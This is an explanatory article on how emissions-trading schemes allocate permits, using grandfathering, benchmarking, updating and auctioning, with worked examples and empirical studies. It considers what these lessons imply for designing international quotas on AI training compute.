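# Allocating Permits by Historical Use: Emissions Trading and the Design of AI Compute Quotas

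## How a cap with permits works, and what a compute cap would divide

Emissions trading, or cap-and-trade, lets a government limit pollution without telling each polluter how much it may emit. The government sets a cap on the total emissions of a group of power stations and factories and issues permits that add up to the cap. Each permit allows its holder to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide (CO2). After the end of each year, every plant must hand in one permit for each tonne it emitted, and before then plants may trade permits with one another. The European Union Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) began in 2005 and is the oldest and largest such scheme in force, according to *Compare ETS*, a database of the world's carbon markets kept by the International Carbon Action Partnership (ICAP). EU law calls its permits "allowances".

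The cap makes permits scarce, so they have a price, and whoever first receives them gets something valuable. Permits sold for an average of €73.43 each at the EU's auctions in 2025. At that price, the 1,185 million permits in the 2026 cap would be worth about €87 billion. The EU at first gave most of its permits free to plants that were already polluting, largely in proportion to their past emissions. It now sells roughly half and is still debating how to allocate the rest.

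Some researchers want a similar cap on the computing power used for artificial intelligence ("compute"), because training the most capable models on data takes very large amounts of it. A government or treaty body that capped total compute would have to decide how to divide it, probably among states first and then among firms. No government appears to run such a quota today, so anyone designing one has only proposals and what can reasonably be inferred from two decades of evidence on carbon permits.

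### One year under a cap

*Emissions trading in practice* (2021), a design handbook by ICAP and the World Bank's Partnership for Market Readiness (PMR), defines the cap as the largest number of permits a government issues over a set period. Most schemes use an absolute cap, a fixed number of tonnes. A few governments fix only the number of permits per unit of output, so the total can grow with the economy. The EU's cap is absolute and falls every year. From 2024 to 2027 the yearly cut is 4.3% of a 2008–12 baseline. Because the baseline is fixed, the cut in tonnes does not shrink as the cap does.

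After setting the cap, the government issues the permits, free or for money, into accounts in an electronic registry. Suppose a plant emits 9,000 tonnes of CO2 during 2025. It measures its emissions under a monitoring plan that the national authority has approved. By the end of March 2026, it must have the total checked by an independent accredited verifier and report it. By the end of September 2026, it must surrender, or permanently give up, 9,000 permits.

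If the firm surrenders only 8,500 permits, 500 too few, it owes a penalty of €100 for each missing tonne (the amount rises with inflation from a 2013 base), so at least €50,000, and the authority publishes its name. It must also still buy and surrender the 500 missing permits. This last duty protects the cap. If firms could just pay the fine, none would pay more than about €100 for a permit, and emissions would exceed the cap once the price reached that level.

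Permit trading determines which plants cut emissions. If a permit costs €70, a plant that can avoid a tonne of emissions for €40 gains €30 by doing so and selling the permit it no longer needs. A plant whose cheapest way to avoid a tonne costs €100 saves €30 by buying that permit instead. The trade leaves total emissions at the level set by the cap.

A plant with a permit to spare can also keep it for a later year, which traders call banking. The EU has allowed banking since 2008, but permits from the first three years expired. It does not allow borrowing, the use of future permits for present emissions. The stock of unused permits in circulation in 2025 was about 1.02 billion, not far short of the whole cap for 2026. When the stock is that large, the Commission, the EU's executive, puts some permits in a reserve instead of auctioning them, about 190 million over the twelve months from September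 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market surplus triggers permit reduction, cutting auction volumes*.

### Four ways to hand out the permits

Monitoring, surrender and penalties work the same way however plants first get their permits. The invented plant illustrates how much the initial allocation alone changes its bill. In the baseline period, the past years the regulator uses for comparison, the plant made 10,000 tonnes of product a year and emitted 8,000 tonnes of CO2. It has since grown and become a little cleaner, and now makes 12,000 tonnes of product a year and emits 9,000 tonnes of CO2. An efficient producer of the same goods would emit 0.6 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of product. A permit costs €70.

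| Method | Free permits | Permits the plant must buy | Cost to the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering | 8,000 | 1,000 | €70,000 |
| Benchmarking | 6,000 (0.6 × 10,000) | 3,000 | €210,000 |
| Benchmarking with updating | 7,200 (0.6 × 12,000) | 1,800 | €126,000 |
| Auctioning | 0 | 9,000 | €630,000 |

Grandfathering means giving out free permits in proportion to past use. (PMR and ICAP call it grandparenting.) The regulator needs one figure per plant, its emissions in the baseline years, and in this example the plant gets the full 8,000. If the cap is tight, the regulator would give every plant permits for the same fraction of its past emissions, say 90%, so that the total fits under the cap.

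Under benchmarking, the regulator multiplies the plant's past output by the emissions rate of an efficient producer, instead of using the plant's own past emissions. In the EU, according to the European Commission's guidance on free allocation, the benchmark reflects the average emissions per unit of product of the most efficient 10% of installations. It is the same for every plant that makes the product, whatever its fuel, technology, size or location. There are 52 product benchmarks and two fallbacks, based on heat and fuel, for goods without their own. A plant that matches its benchmark gets, in principle, all the permits it needs. The invented plant emits 0.75 tonnes per tonne of product, more than its benchmark, so it gets fewer permits than it needs.

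The plants' claims under this formula can add up to more than the number of permits available. When they do, the EU cuts every claim by the same proportion. According to *Free allocation in the EU emissions trading system* (López Hernández, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, claims were cut to 94.27% of their original size in 2013 and to 78.01% by 2020. At the 2020 rate, the plant's 6,000 free permits would have been cut to about 4,680.

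With either of these formulas, a regulator can also use updating, which means recalculating free permits from recent activity, so that what a plant does now changes what it receives later. In the purest form, which the handbook calls output-based allocation, the regulator multiplies the benchmark by the plant's actual output in the same period. The regulator then cannot know the total number of free permits in advance and needs an extra rule to keep within the cap.

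The EU has used a partial version, called dynamic allocation, since 2021. Each year the authorities average a plant's output over two years and change its free permits only if that average differs from the historical level by 15% or more. If the invented plant made 12,000 tonnes in both years, its average is 20% above the baseline and its free permits rise to 7,200. If it made 10,000 in the first year and 12,000 in the second, its average is only 10% above and its free permits stay at 6,000. The extra permits come from the new entrants' reserve, which the EU holds back mainly for plants that start up later.

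Auctioning replaces the formula with competitive bidding for permits, and the government keeps the money. The plant pays for all 9,000 permits, so its bill is nine times what it was under grandfathering, although it surrenders the same number in September.

### The EU's four phases

The EU has used all of these methods, usually more than one at once. It runs its market in multi-year phases and has changed the rules between them. The caps in this table cover power stations and industrial plants, and are measured in millions of tonnes of CO2 or the equivalent in other gases. The figures come from ICAP.

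| Phase | Cap | Main method | Share free or sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2005–07) | 2,096 in 2005 | Free allocation under national plans, mostly by grandfathering | Almost all free |
| 2 (2008–12) | 2,049 in 2008 | Free allocation under national plans | About 90% free, about 3% auctioned |
| 3 (2013–20) | 2,084 in 2013, falling to 1,816 in 2020 | Auctioning, with benchmarks for industry | Up to 57% auctioned |
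| 4 (2021–30) | 1,185 in 2026 | Auctioning, with benchmarks and updating for industry | Up to 57% auctioned |

The two shares for phase 2 are rounded estimates and do not account for every permit. The caps are also hard to compare across phases, because the group of plants they covered kept changing. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway joined in phase 2, producers of aluminium, ammonia and petrochemicals were added in phase 3, and the United Kingdom left in 2021. The rise from 2,049 to 2,084 is therefore poor evidence that the EU loosened its cap. In the first two phases, the cap was the sum of the amounts in the member states' national plans. The EU has set a single cap since 2013.

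Since 2013, the main division has been between electricity and manufacturing. Power stations buy their permits, apart from some exceptions in lower-income member states, while manufacturers still receive many of theirs free. The European Commission's *The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*, updated in September 2026, puts auction revenue since 2013 at more than €270 billion and the value of free allowances from 2013 to 2025 at about €255 billion. Although auctioning has been the official default throughout this period, the EU has given away permits worth nearly as much as those it has sold. Bruegel's *Europe’s emissions trading system is an ally, not an enemy* (2026) notes that free permits have brought some industries windfall profits. Free allocation would continue beyond 2030 under the reform that the Commission proposed in July 2026.

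### Units of compute

A carbon permit covers one tonne. For compute there are two obvious candidates for the unit, and they measure different things.

One unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Researchers describe the size of a training run by the total number of FLOP it took, written as a power of ten. For example, 10^25 FLOP is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. The other unit, the H100-equivalent, measures hardware. AI chips differ in speed, so analysts convert a mixed stock of them into the number of Nvidia H100s (a common AI chip) that would perform the same. Speed, in FLOP per second, links the two units. An H100 performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second in the kind of arithmetic common in training. Ten thousand of them at full speed would reach 10^25 FLOP in about twelve days, and one thousand would need nearly four months.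 Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

A regulator can cap the use of compute or the ownership of chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) calls the first a FLOP cap, a limit on the operations that an actor may use in a period, and the second a hardware cap, a limit on the capacity available to it. The carbon market is a cap on use, since it counts emissions and does not limit how many boilers a firm may own. A laboratory under a hardware cap can get more operations by running its chips for longer, while one under a FLOP cap has to get more out of each operation.

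The same paper estimates how many past improvements in AI algorithms would have been possible under caps of various sizes, and concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Caps far below the scale of a 2025 frontier training run might slow it somewhat. A cap sized to stop the largest runs would therefore still allow much of the research that makes smaller runs more effective. It would probably have to fall over time to keep the same effect, as the EU's emissions cap does for other reasons.

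The choice of unit also settles who needs the permits. Many AI developers rent their computing power from cloud companies, so a cap on ownership would require the data centre's owner to hold permits, while a cap on use would require the developer training the model to hold them. The carbon market is a poor guide to how much banking a compute quota should allow. A firm that banks carbon permits emits a tonne later instead of now, with little effect on the climate. A firm that banked several years of FLOP permits could use them all on one enormous training run, which may be what the cap is meant to prevent.

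### Why compute looks countable

Any plan to ration compute relies on the fact that compute comes from hardware that few firms can make. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) describe these firms in *How to Catch a GPU* (a GPU is the type of chip on which most AI runs). The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that turns them into AI processors. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that the processors need. One company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. With so few factories, inspectors could in principle follow each new chip from the production line to the building where it ends up.

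Chips already sold are harder to follow. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China and about 3.4 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Epoch has matched only 15% of all the chips to specific buildings, though it was looking only for very large sites.

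Larger data centres are easier to detect. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size, so satellites can usually identify it. A site with 1,000 has cooling units like those on a hospital or a hotel, and one with 100 fits in a twelve-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that detection weakens below roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they take that figure from a single analysis of public imagery, and intelligence agencies may well do better. However, Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000.

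To count FLOP rather than just chips, inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing. Proposed methods include measuring a site's power draw and network traffic, building monitoring functions into the chips, and rerunning a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. These would serve the same purpose as monitoring plans and accredited verifiers do for carbon, but the carbon methods are already routine, and nobody has yet used the compute methods across a whole industry under a treaty. A regulator that had to start soon would find it easier to count chip ownership than FLOP.

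### Thresholds and quotas

Many proposals to limit AI through compute set a threshold for training runs. Runs above it are forbidden or need a licence, and runs below it are unrestricted. These proposals don't limit total compute, so there are no shares to divide among firms. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP per run. Ten firms could each carry out five runs at nine-tenths of the threshold, using 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP between them, without breaking any rule. An eleventh firm could do the same without reducing what the first ten are allowed to use.

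A quota caps total compute use. If the limit is 10^26 FLOP a year for everyone together, one firm's run leaves less for the rest, and somebody has to decide how to divide the total. A licensing scheme can become a quota. An authority that licenses every applicant who meets its safety conditions is applying a threshold, but if it limits the number of licences, they become scarce permits and it needs a rule for allocating them.

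Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI, all of which contain detailed measures for verification or enforcement. Four give numbers, all of them thresholds, and their ceilings on training runs differ by up to a factor of a thousand. Al Ramiah and colleagues would forbid training runs above 10^25 FLOP. Scher and colleagues would forbid them above 10^24 and monitor them above 10^22. Miotti and colleagues, and separately Aguirre, would forbid them above 10^27 and require a licence from 10^25.

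Three of the four add a hardware threshold. Miotti and colleagues would forbid computing speeds above 10^19 FLOP per second, or roughly 10,000 H100s, which is close to the size at which satellite detection stops being reliable. Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring at 16 H100s, far too few to be visible from outside, so that tier would have to rely on declarations and records. The other four proposals deal mainly with verification methods and leave the threshold open.

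Two of the eight, by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Scher and colleagues, also list caps on chip production. Such a cap is effectively a quota, since some buyers would get chips and others would not, but Koopmanschap and Barten record neither its size nor a rule for allocating the chips. Their comparison also leaves out proposals that discuss institutions but say little about enforcement, so it cannot show whether anyone has proposed a quota. A few people have proposed one. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) discusses a plan by Larsen and colleagues to cap compute production and sell tradable permits for it, and *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes tradable allowances for running finished models, with training left uncapped.

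The following sections cover a quota designer's choices in the order they arise. They begin with whether the choice of who receives permits affects efficiency, then cover which past years should count, who profits, how to treat entrants and closures, how benchmarks can replace past emissions, how to sell permits, and how a government moves from giving them away to selling them. They then turn to compute and how to divide it among states and among firms.

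## Whether it matters for efficiency who receives the permits

A firm that gets a permit free is better off than one that has to buy it, but using the permit costs both the same. The firm with the free permit gives up the money it could have made by selling it, an opportunity cost equal to the price the other firm pays. If both firms recognize this, the government's allocation of permits affects who gets richer, but the market determines which firms cut emissions, and the total cost of the cuts is the same whoever received the permits. Hahn and Stavins (2012), in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*, call this the independence property. They stress that it lets a legislature set the cap and then give permits to whichever interests it needs to win over, without changing the environmental result or the total cost to society.

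In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Ronald Coase discussed a rancher whose cattle trample a neighbour's crops. If the two can bargain at no cost, they will agree on the herd size that gives them the largest joint income, whether or not the law makes the rancher pay for the damage. The law affects only who pays whom. David Montgomery applied this idea to pollution in *Markets in Licenses and Efficient Pollution Control Programs* (1972), proving that a competitive permit market meets a cap at the lowest cost from any starting allocation.

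### A proof with two firms

Suppose that firms A and B each emit 60 tonnes and the government caps their combined emissions at 90, so they must cut 30 tonnes between them. A firm's marginal abatement cost is the cost of cutting one more tonne. This is €2*a* for firm A once it has cut *a* tonnes, and €4*b* for firm B once it has cut *b* tonnes, so A spends €*a*² in total on its cuts and B spends €2*b*².

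Let *p* be the price of a permit and *E* the number that A receives free. A emits 60 − *a* tonnes, so it has to buy 60 − *a* − *E* permits (if this is negative, it has permits to sell). Its total bill is:

*a*² + *p*(60 − *a* − *E*)

Cutting one more tonne adds 2*a* to this bill and takes *p* off it, so A keeps cutting until 2*a* = *p*. The free permits lower the bill by *pE* however much A cuts, so they don't affect its decision. B's free permits don't affect its decision either, and B cuts until 4*b* = *p*.

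The two cuts must add up to 30, so *p*/2 + *p*/4 = 30 and the price is €40. A cuts 20 tonnes at a cost of €400, B cuts 10 at a cost of €200, and the 90 permits are worth €3,600. None of these figures depends on who held the permits at the start. The two firms' bills do depend on it:

| Who starts with the 90 permits | Net cost to A | Net cost to B | Paid to the state | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
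| 45 each | €200 | €400 | €0 | €600 |
| A has all | −€1,600 | €2,200 | €0 | €600 |
| B has all | €2,000 | −€1,400 | €0 | €600 |
| The state auctions all | €2,000 | €2,200 | €3,600 | €600 |

The permits are worth six times as much as the cuts cost, so firms have good reason to lobby over who receives them, even if the allocation makes no difference to efficiency.

All of this depends on trade. If the firms had 45 permits each and could not trade, each would cut 15 tonnes and the total cost would be €675. If A had all 90 and could not sell any, B would have to stop emitting, at a cost of €7,200.

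The proof also assumes that trading permits costs nothing, that no firm can affect the permit price, that nothing a firm does changes its own allocation, and that every firm treats the money it could get by selling a permit as a cost of using it. Hahn and Stavins examine what happens when conditions like these fail.

### Trading costs

Finding a buyer, paying a broker and learning the rules all cost money. Suppose the buyer pays a fee of €6 for each permit in the example. If A is the seller, it now cuts 19 tonnes and B cuts 11. If A is the buyer, it cuts 21 and B cuts 9. The cuts cost €603 in both cases, hardly more than before, but the fees come to €24 if each firm starts with 45 permits and €234 if B starts with all 90. The closer the first allocation is to the final one, the less the firms spend on trading.

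Stavins (1995) showed in *Transaction Costs and Tradeable Permits* that the effect of free permits on a firm's emissions depends on how the trading fee changes with the size of the trade. If each further permit costs more to trade than the last, a firm with more free permits will emit more. This is because it has fewer permits to buy at the rising fee or, if it has a surplus, faces a higher fee on the last permits it sells. If large trades get a discount, a firm with more free permits will emit less. Firms also tend to rely on the permits they already have if they doubt that the regulator will approve a trade.

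Judges have also doubted the independence property. Fowlie and Perloff (2008), in *Distributing Pollution Rights in Cap-and-Trade Programs*, quote a US appeals court that ruled against a large emissions trading programme in 2008 and thought it "hardly likely" that trading costs were small. In the EU they seem to be small for most firms. Zaklan (2021), in *Coase and Cap-and-Trade*, cites an estimate of €0.50 to €1.50 per permit, which is at most 2% of the average auction price in 2025. However, some of the costs are fixed, such as the staff time spent learning how the market works, so the cost per permit is higher for a small plant that needs only a few hundred permits.

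### Large holders who can move the price

In *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (1984), Robert Hahn analyzed the case where one firm is big enough to influence the price. Suppose B now stands for many small firms that together have B's costs but can't affect the price individually. A knows that selling fewer permits will raise the price.

At any price *p*, the small firms cut *p*/4 tonnes, which leaves A to cut 30 − *p*/4. A's bill is (30 − *p*/4)² + *p*(30 + *p*/4 − *E*), which is smallest when *p* = 1.6 × (*E* − 15), so this time the price depends on *E*.

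| Permits A starts with | Price | A cuts | Small firms cut | Cost of the cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | €8 | 28 | 2 | €792 |
| 40 | €40 | 20 | 10 | €600 |
| 60 | €72 | 12 | 18 | €792 |
| 90 | €120 | 0 | 30 | €1,800 |

When A has 90 permits, it cuts nothing, keeps 60 and sells 30 at €120 each. It earns €3,600, compared with a net €1,600 in the competitive market, but the total cost of cutting emissions is three times as high as necessary. When A has only 20 permits, it is a buyer, and it cuts its own emissions by more than is efficient to keep the price it pays low. The outcome is efficient only when A starts with exactly the 40 permits it would use in a competitive market, because then it does not need to trade and gains nothing from moving the price.

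An auction would not solve this by itself. A would start with no permits, so it would again be a large buyer. In this example, it would hold back its bids until the price fell to almost nothing, and the cuts would cost €900.

Fowlie and Perloff cite strong evidence from Kolstad and Wolak (2003) that some power companies in California used their purchases of pollution permits in 2000 and 2001 to raise the price of electricity. After permit prices jumped, the regulator took power companies out of the permit market in January 2001 and instead charged them $7.50 for each pound of pollution above their allocation.

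The EU market covers thousands of plants, so no single company is likely to have this much influence over the permit price. A compute quota could be different because a few developers would probably need most of the permits. The regulator would have to guess their needs well to avoid giving one of them a large surplus.

### Rules and habits that change the cost of emitting

Under updating, *E* is no longer fixed. Suppose that each tonne A emits this year earns it an extra half a permit next year, while B's allocation stays the same. Emitting a tonne now costs A only half the permit price, so it cuts until 2*a* = *p*/2. Both firms cut 15 tonnes, the price rises to €60 and the total cost is €675, which eliminates the whole gain from trade. If the same rule applied to both firms, A and B would go back to cutting 20 and 10 tonnes, but the price would be €80. Real firms can also cut emissions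 by producing less. The EU weakens the incentive to do so by tying free permits to output, which works like a subsidy for production.

Unequal regulation can have a similar effect. Some electricity companies sell at market prices, while others charge a tariff that a regulator sets from their recorded costs. The regulator might count a free permit as costing nothing but let the company recover what it pays for a bought one. Customers would then pay less for power if the company received its permits free, and they would use more. Regulated companies may also prefer installing expensive equipment to buying cheaper permits, if the tariff lets them earn a return on the equipment. Reguant and Ellerman (2008), in *Grandfathering and the endowment effect*, note that an earlier study by Fowlie found an effect of this regulation in a US permit market for nitrogen oxides.

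The last condition is that managers count using a free permit as a cost. Some may instead emit as much as their allocation allows. If both firms in the example did this with 45 permits each, they would each cut 15 tonnes, and the cost would again be €675. There is some evidence that real firms behave this way. Zaklan cites Venmans (2016), who found that Belgian industrial companies in the EU ETS invested more in cutting emissions when they had fewer permits than they needed than when they had a surplus. The independence property implies that a surplus should not affect this investment.

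### Testing the property in real markets

It is hard to test whether free permits change emissions, because regulators usually give more permits to plants that already emit more. Allocations and emissions would therefore be correlated even if the permits had no effect. A good test needs differences in allocation that are unrelated to how much plants would otherwise emit.

Fowlie and Perloff found random variation in free permits in the Regional Clean Air Incentives Market (RECLAIM), which began in 1994 and capped nitrogen oxides from 392 plants and other sites around Los Angeles. The regulator worried that firms would all rush to trade at the end of the year, so it randomly assigned each site to a compliance year running either from January to December or from July to June. Free permits fell in steps at the start of each compliance year, so from January to June the sites in the July group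 still had the previous year's larger allocation. This gave them 13% more permits on average.

A simple regression suggested that a site with 10% more permits emitted 4–5% more. When Fowlie and Perloff used only the random part of the difference in allocation, they found no statistically significant effect. In their most robust analyses, the simple estimate fell outside the new estimate's 95% confidence interval.

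RECLAIM was a reasonably demanding place for the property to hold, since trading there was neither cheap nor reliable. Brokers at first charged $150 per trade plus 3.5% of its value, clients repeatedly sued one of the main brokers for failing to deliver permits they had paid for, and by 2003 12% of sites had never traded. But the experiment only changed the timing of permits. Two identical sites in different groups received the same number over the life of the programme, so the result says little about what a firm would do if it lost its free permits for good. The estimates are also imprecise. A summary of the article published in 2013, J-PAL's *Distributing Pollution Rights in Cap-and-Trade Programs in the United States*, puts the difference in permits at 15% and says the standard errors were too large to rule out every economically significant effect. (J-PAL is a research centre that promotes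 randomised experiments.)

Reguant and Ellerman studied Spanish coal power in the first phase of the EU ETS. Spain gave each coal plant permits in proportion to its past emissions divided by the square of its emissions rate, so cleaner plants received more than they would have under a simple proportional rule. The cost of the permits a plant needs rises linearly with its emissions rate, so Reguant and Ellerman assumed that the squared rate could affect a plant's decisions only through its number of free permits. They admit this is a strong assumption.

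They used daily data on 36 generating units at 19 plants from 2002 to 2006 to estimate how likely each unit was to run on a given day. A rise in a unit's carbon cost made it less likely to run by about as much as an equal rise in the electricity price made it more likely, so the companies did count the value of the free permits they were using. In the preferred estimate, the size of the allocation had almost no effect on whether a unit ran. The standard errors suggest that a unit with 10% more free permits than its proportional share could have been up to about three percentage points more or less likely to run, so any effect was probably modest. The test covers only day-to-day running, and a company might react differently when it decides whether to close a plant or build a new one.

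Zaklan tested a much larger change. From 2013, most power companies in the EU lost their free permits, while those in eight lower-income member states could keep some. He compared the 2009–2017 emissions of 304 companies that lost free permits with those of 81 companies in the eight states. Before matching, the companies that lost their permits cut emissions by 9–13% more than the others, but the two groups' emissions were already following different trends before 2013. When he matched companies with similar past emissions, the gap shrank to 5–8% and was no longer statistically significant. In one of these matched estimates, the companies that lost their permits each bought about 380,000 more permits a year, as one would expect from the independence property.

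The smallest quarter of companies, by contrast, cut emissions by 14–19%, and their permit purchases did not rise significantly. Zaklan suggests that trading costs or habits of thought may have led them to cut emissions rather than buy permits. These companies account for less than 1% of the sector's emissions, so their response makes little difference to the overall cost of the cap.

The main finding of no effect is less certain than it sounds. The margin of error on one of the matched estimates runs from a fall of about 17% to a rise of about 8%. Permits also cost less than €10 throughout 2013–17, so the companies could cheaply replace the ones they had lost. The comparison group is imperfect too, because its free permits came with a duty to invest in modernising the power sector. Teixidó, who studied this exemption, reports that up to 70% of the investment went into upgrading coal-fired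 units. The upgrades might have lowered emissions by making the units more efficient, or raised them by keeping the units running for longer.

### A replication with the opposite sign

Coiffard, Deperrois and colleagues (2024), in *Replication Study of "Coase and cap-and-trade" (Zaklan 2023)*, reran Zaklan's analysis and found no errors in the code. They agreed that the data do not reject independence for the sector as a whole, but found the estimates too imprecise to show that it holds. In the raw comparison, they found significantly lower emissions in 2014 and 2015 among the companies that had lost their permits.

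Zaklan's finding about small companies held up less well. He had defined "small" with a limit of about 41,000 tonnes a year for companies that lost their permits and about 215,000 for the comparison group. When Coiffard and colleagues used one limit of about 55,000 tonnes for both groups, the fall in emissions became a statistically insignificant rise.

Coiffard and colleagues got their most surprising result when they changed which companies counted as having lost free permits. Zaklan had classified companies by country, but many power companies in the countries that ended free allocation still received some permits for producing heat. Only 21% of the companies he counted as losing their permits received none. Coiffard and colleagues used the number of permits each company actually received. When they compared matched companies, those whose free permits covered less than half of their emissions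 emitted about 21% more than the others after 2012. Those whose free permits fell by more than the median emitted about 17% more. Most of these tests reject the hypothesis that emissions are independent of free allocation, but the effect is in the opposite direction from Zaklan's estimates, and Coiffard and colleagues could not explain why.

Part of the first result may come from how it was measured. A company that increases its emissions automatically has a smaller share of them covered by free permits, so growing companies are more likely to be counted as having "lost" permits. That would not explain the second result, which depends only on the number of permits, but differences in demand might. The companies that lost the most were probably those that produced electricity and little heat, and demand for the two may have moved differently after 2012. Discounts on large trades could in theory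 produce the same pattern, but not a difference of around 20% when trading costs at most €1.50 a permit. The replication is a good reason not to treat Zaklan's result as settled, but it is weak evidence that taking away free permits makes companies pollute more.

These studies mostly cover power companies, and their estimates are often imprecise. They suggest that how a government first allocates permits has a small effect on emissions in a large market where trading is cheap. The case for applying this to industry is weaker, given Venmans's findings in Belgium, and no study has tested a market with only a few large buyers.

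### The revenue a government gives up

The independence property concerns only the cost of cutting emissions. A government that gives permits away also gives up revenue, and it must raise that money another way or spend less.

Taxes on wages and profits discourage some work and investment that would otherwise be worthwhile. In *General Equilibrium Computations of the Marginal Welfare Costs of Taxes in the United States*, Ballard, Shoven and Whalley (1985) estimated this loss at 17 to 56 cents for each extra dollar of tax revenue, on top of the dollar itself. Suppose the loss is 30 cents. If the government in the example sold its permits for €3,600 and cut taxes by the same amount, the economy would gain €1,080, more than the €600 cost of cutting emissions.

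Goulder, Parry and colleagues (1999) built the argument into a model of the whole economy in *The cost-effectiveness of alternative instruments for environmental protection in a second-best setting*. A cap makes polluting goods more expensive, so wages buy less and people have less reason to work, much as they would after a rise in income tax. This happens whether the government sells the permits or gives them away. If it sells them, it can use the money to cut taxes and offset much of the damage. If it gives them away, it has little money to do so. In their model, existing taxes raised the cost of every policy studied, typically by 35% or more, and could raise the cost of a cap with free permits by several hundred percent.

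The problem is worst when emissions cuts are modest, because firms then hold many permits and spend little on cutting emissions. With a cap of 30 tonnes instead of 90, the two firms in the example would spend €5,400 on emissions cuts, and the permits would still be worth €3,600. Tax cuts would then save much less relative to the cost of the policy.

In *Tradeable carbon permit auctions*, Cramton and Kerr (2002) used this as one of their main arguments for selling carbon permits. They also argued that auctions give governments more freedom to decide who bears the cost, encourage innovation and reduce political fighting over who gets free permits.

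The main reply is that governments may not use the auction revenue to cut taxes. If the €3,600 paid for projects worth only 70 cents for each euro spent, the economy would lose €1,080, as much as the tax cut would have gained. Giving the permits to firms would have avoided that loss. But if the government would have carried out the projects anyway, the auction revenue replaces taxes and the economy gets the full gain. So the disagreement is largely about what a particular government would do with extra money, which economic theory cannot settle.

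The EU makes little use of tax cuts. Since 2023, its law has required member states to spend all their auction revenue, or an equivalent sum, on climate and energy. Whether that is better than giving the permits away depends on how good the projects are and whether governments would have paid for them anyway.

When the government gives permits away, it recovers some of the revenue it gives up, because firms pay tax on the profits they make from them. With a 25% profits tax, the government in the example would get back €900 of the €3,600, and the gain from selling the permits and cutting taxes would fall from €1,080 to €810. This assumes the firms' owners pay the tax in the same country. If foreign companies held many of the permits, more of the value would go abroad, and the government would have a stronger case for selling them.

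## Choosing the past years that count

To give out permits in proportion to past use, a regulator must pick the years, decide whether to measure emissions, fuel or output, combine several years into one figure per firm, and find a source for the data. In the two-firm example, the permits were worth six times as much as the cuts cost, so each of these choices can move a lot of money between firms.

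A single year makes a poor baseline, because a plant may have been closed for repairs for half of it. Regulators usually look at several years and use either the average or each firm's highest-emission years. Suppose firm C emits 100 tonnes every year, while firm D alternates between 50 and 150. If the regulator uses the average, they get equal shares. If it counts only the highest years, C's figure is still 100 but D's is 150, so D gets 60% of the permits.

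The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses a best-years rule for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerant gases that warm the climate. It bases each firm's permits on the three years between 2011 and 2019 in which the firm produced or imported the most. This protects a firm that had a fire or lost a big customer, but it favours firms whose output swings widely.

A baseline of past emissions also penalizes firms that cut early. Suppose two identical plants each emit 10,000 tonnes a year. One cuts to 7,000 before the baseline period and the other waits. The regulator then gives each plant permits for 90% of its baseline emissions, so the first gets 6,300 and the second 9,000. When the market opens, the second plant also cuts to 7,000 and has 2,000 permits to sell, while the first has to buy 700. At €70 a permit, waiting is worth €189,000 a year. Best-years rules reduce the penalty if the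 period reaches back to before the cut.

### Sulphur dioxide and the fuel of 1985–87

The first large scheme that required these choices was the US market in sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. Congress created the market for power stations in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990. *Allocation and Uncertainty* (Nash, 2009) describes the formula that applied from 2000. The government multiplied a plant's average yearly fuel use in 1985–87 by the plant's own 1985 emission rate or by 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units (BTU, a measure of the heat in the fuel), whichever was lower.

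Here is what the formula gives three invented plants that each burned 20 trillion BTU of fuel a year:

| Emission rate (pounds per million BTU) | Yearly emissions (US tons) | Free permits a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 40,000 | 12,000 |
| 2.0 | 20,000 | 12,000 |
| 0.6 | 6,000 | 6,000 |

A plant that had cut its rate from 4 pounds to 2 before 1985 lost no permits, because any rate above 1.2 qualified for the same number. A plant that had cut its rate to 0.6 got half as many as the dirtiest plant, although it had enough for its own emissions. The formula therefore protected early cuts only down to the 1.2-pound standard. It also gave fewer permits to a plant that generated the same electricity from less fuel.

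Nash cites Leigh Raymond's argument for basing permits on a company's past fuel use but not on its past emission rates. Burning fuel to make electricity benefits the community and so gives a company some claim to keep doing it, while polluting more per unit of fuel does not. Fishing is different because the catch is the useful product, so a quota based on past catches rewards the work directly.

The choice of fuel had practical advantages too. Power companies already reported their fuel use to the federal government, and by 1990 they could no longer change how much coal they had burned in 1985. They still lobbied heavily, but over the allocation formula, since they couldn't change the data. The main drawback of the old baseline was that it went out of date. Nash (2009) says that one allocation scheme was to govern all of 2000–09, so a plant's fuel use in the mid-1980s still determined its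 permits more than twenty years later.

### National plans on a short timetable

The EU had much less to work with. Directive 2003/87/EC, the October 2003 law that created the EU ETS, required existing member states to publish their national plans by the end of March 2004. Each plan had to state how many permits the country would issue for 2005–07 and list the plants that would get them. States had to give away at least 95% of the permits. The directive set general criteria for the plans but no common baseline years, and let each state decide whether to reward early cuts. Germany mostly used average emissions in 2000–02. Britain used the average for 1998–2003 and left out each plant's lowest year.

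Governments could calculate national emissions from fuel statistics, but most had no complete record of emissions from each plant. They had to ask the firms, and often had little legal power to demand answers and little time to check them. The firms knew that a higher figure would probably bring them more permits, and independent verification did not begin until the market opened.

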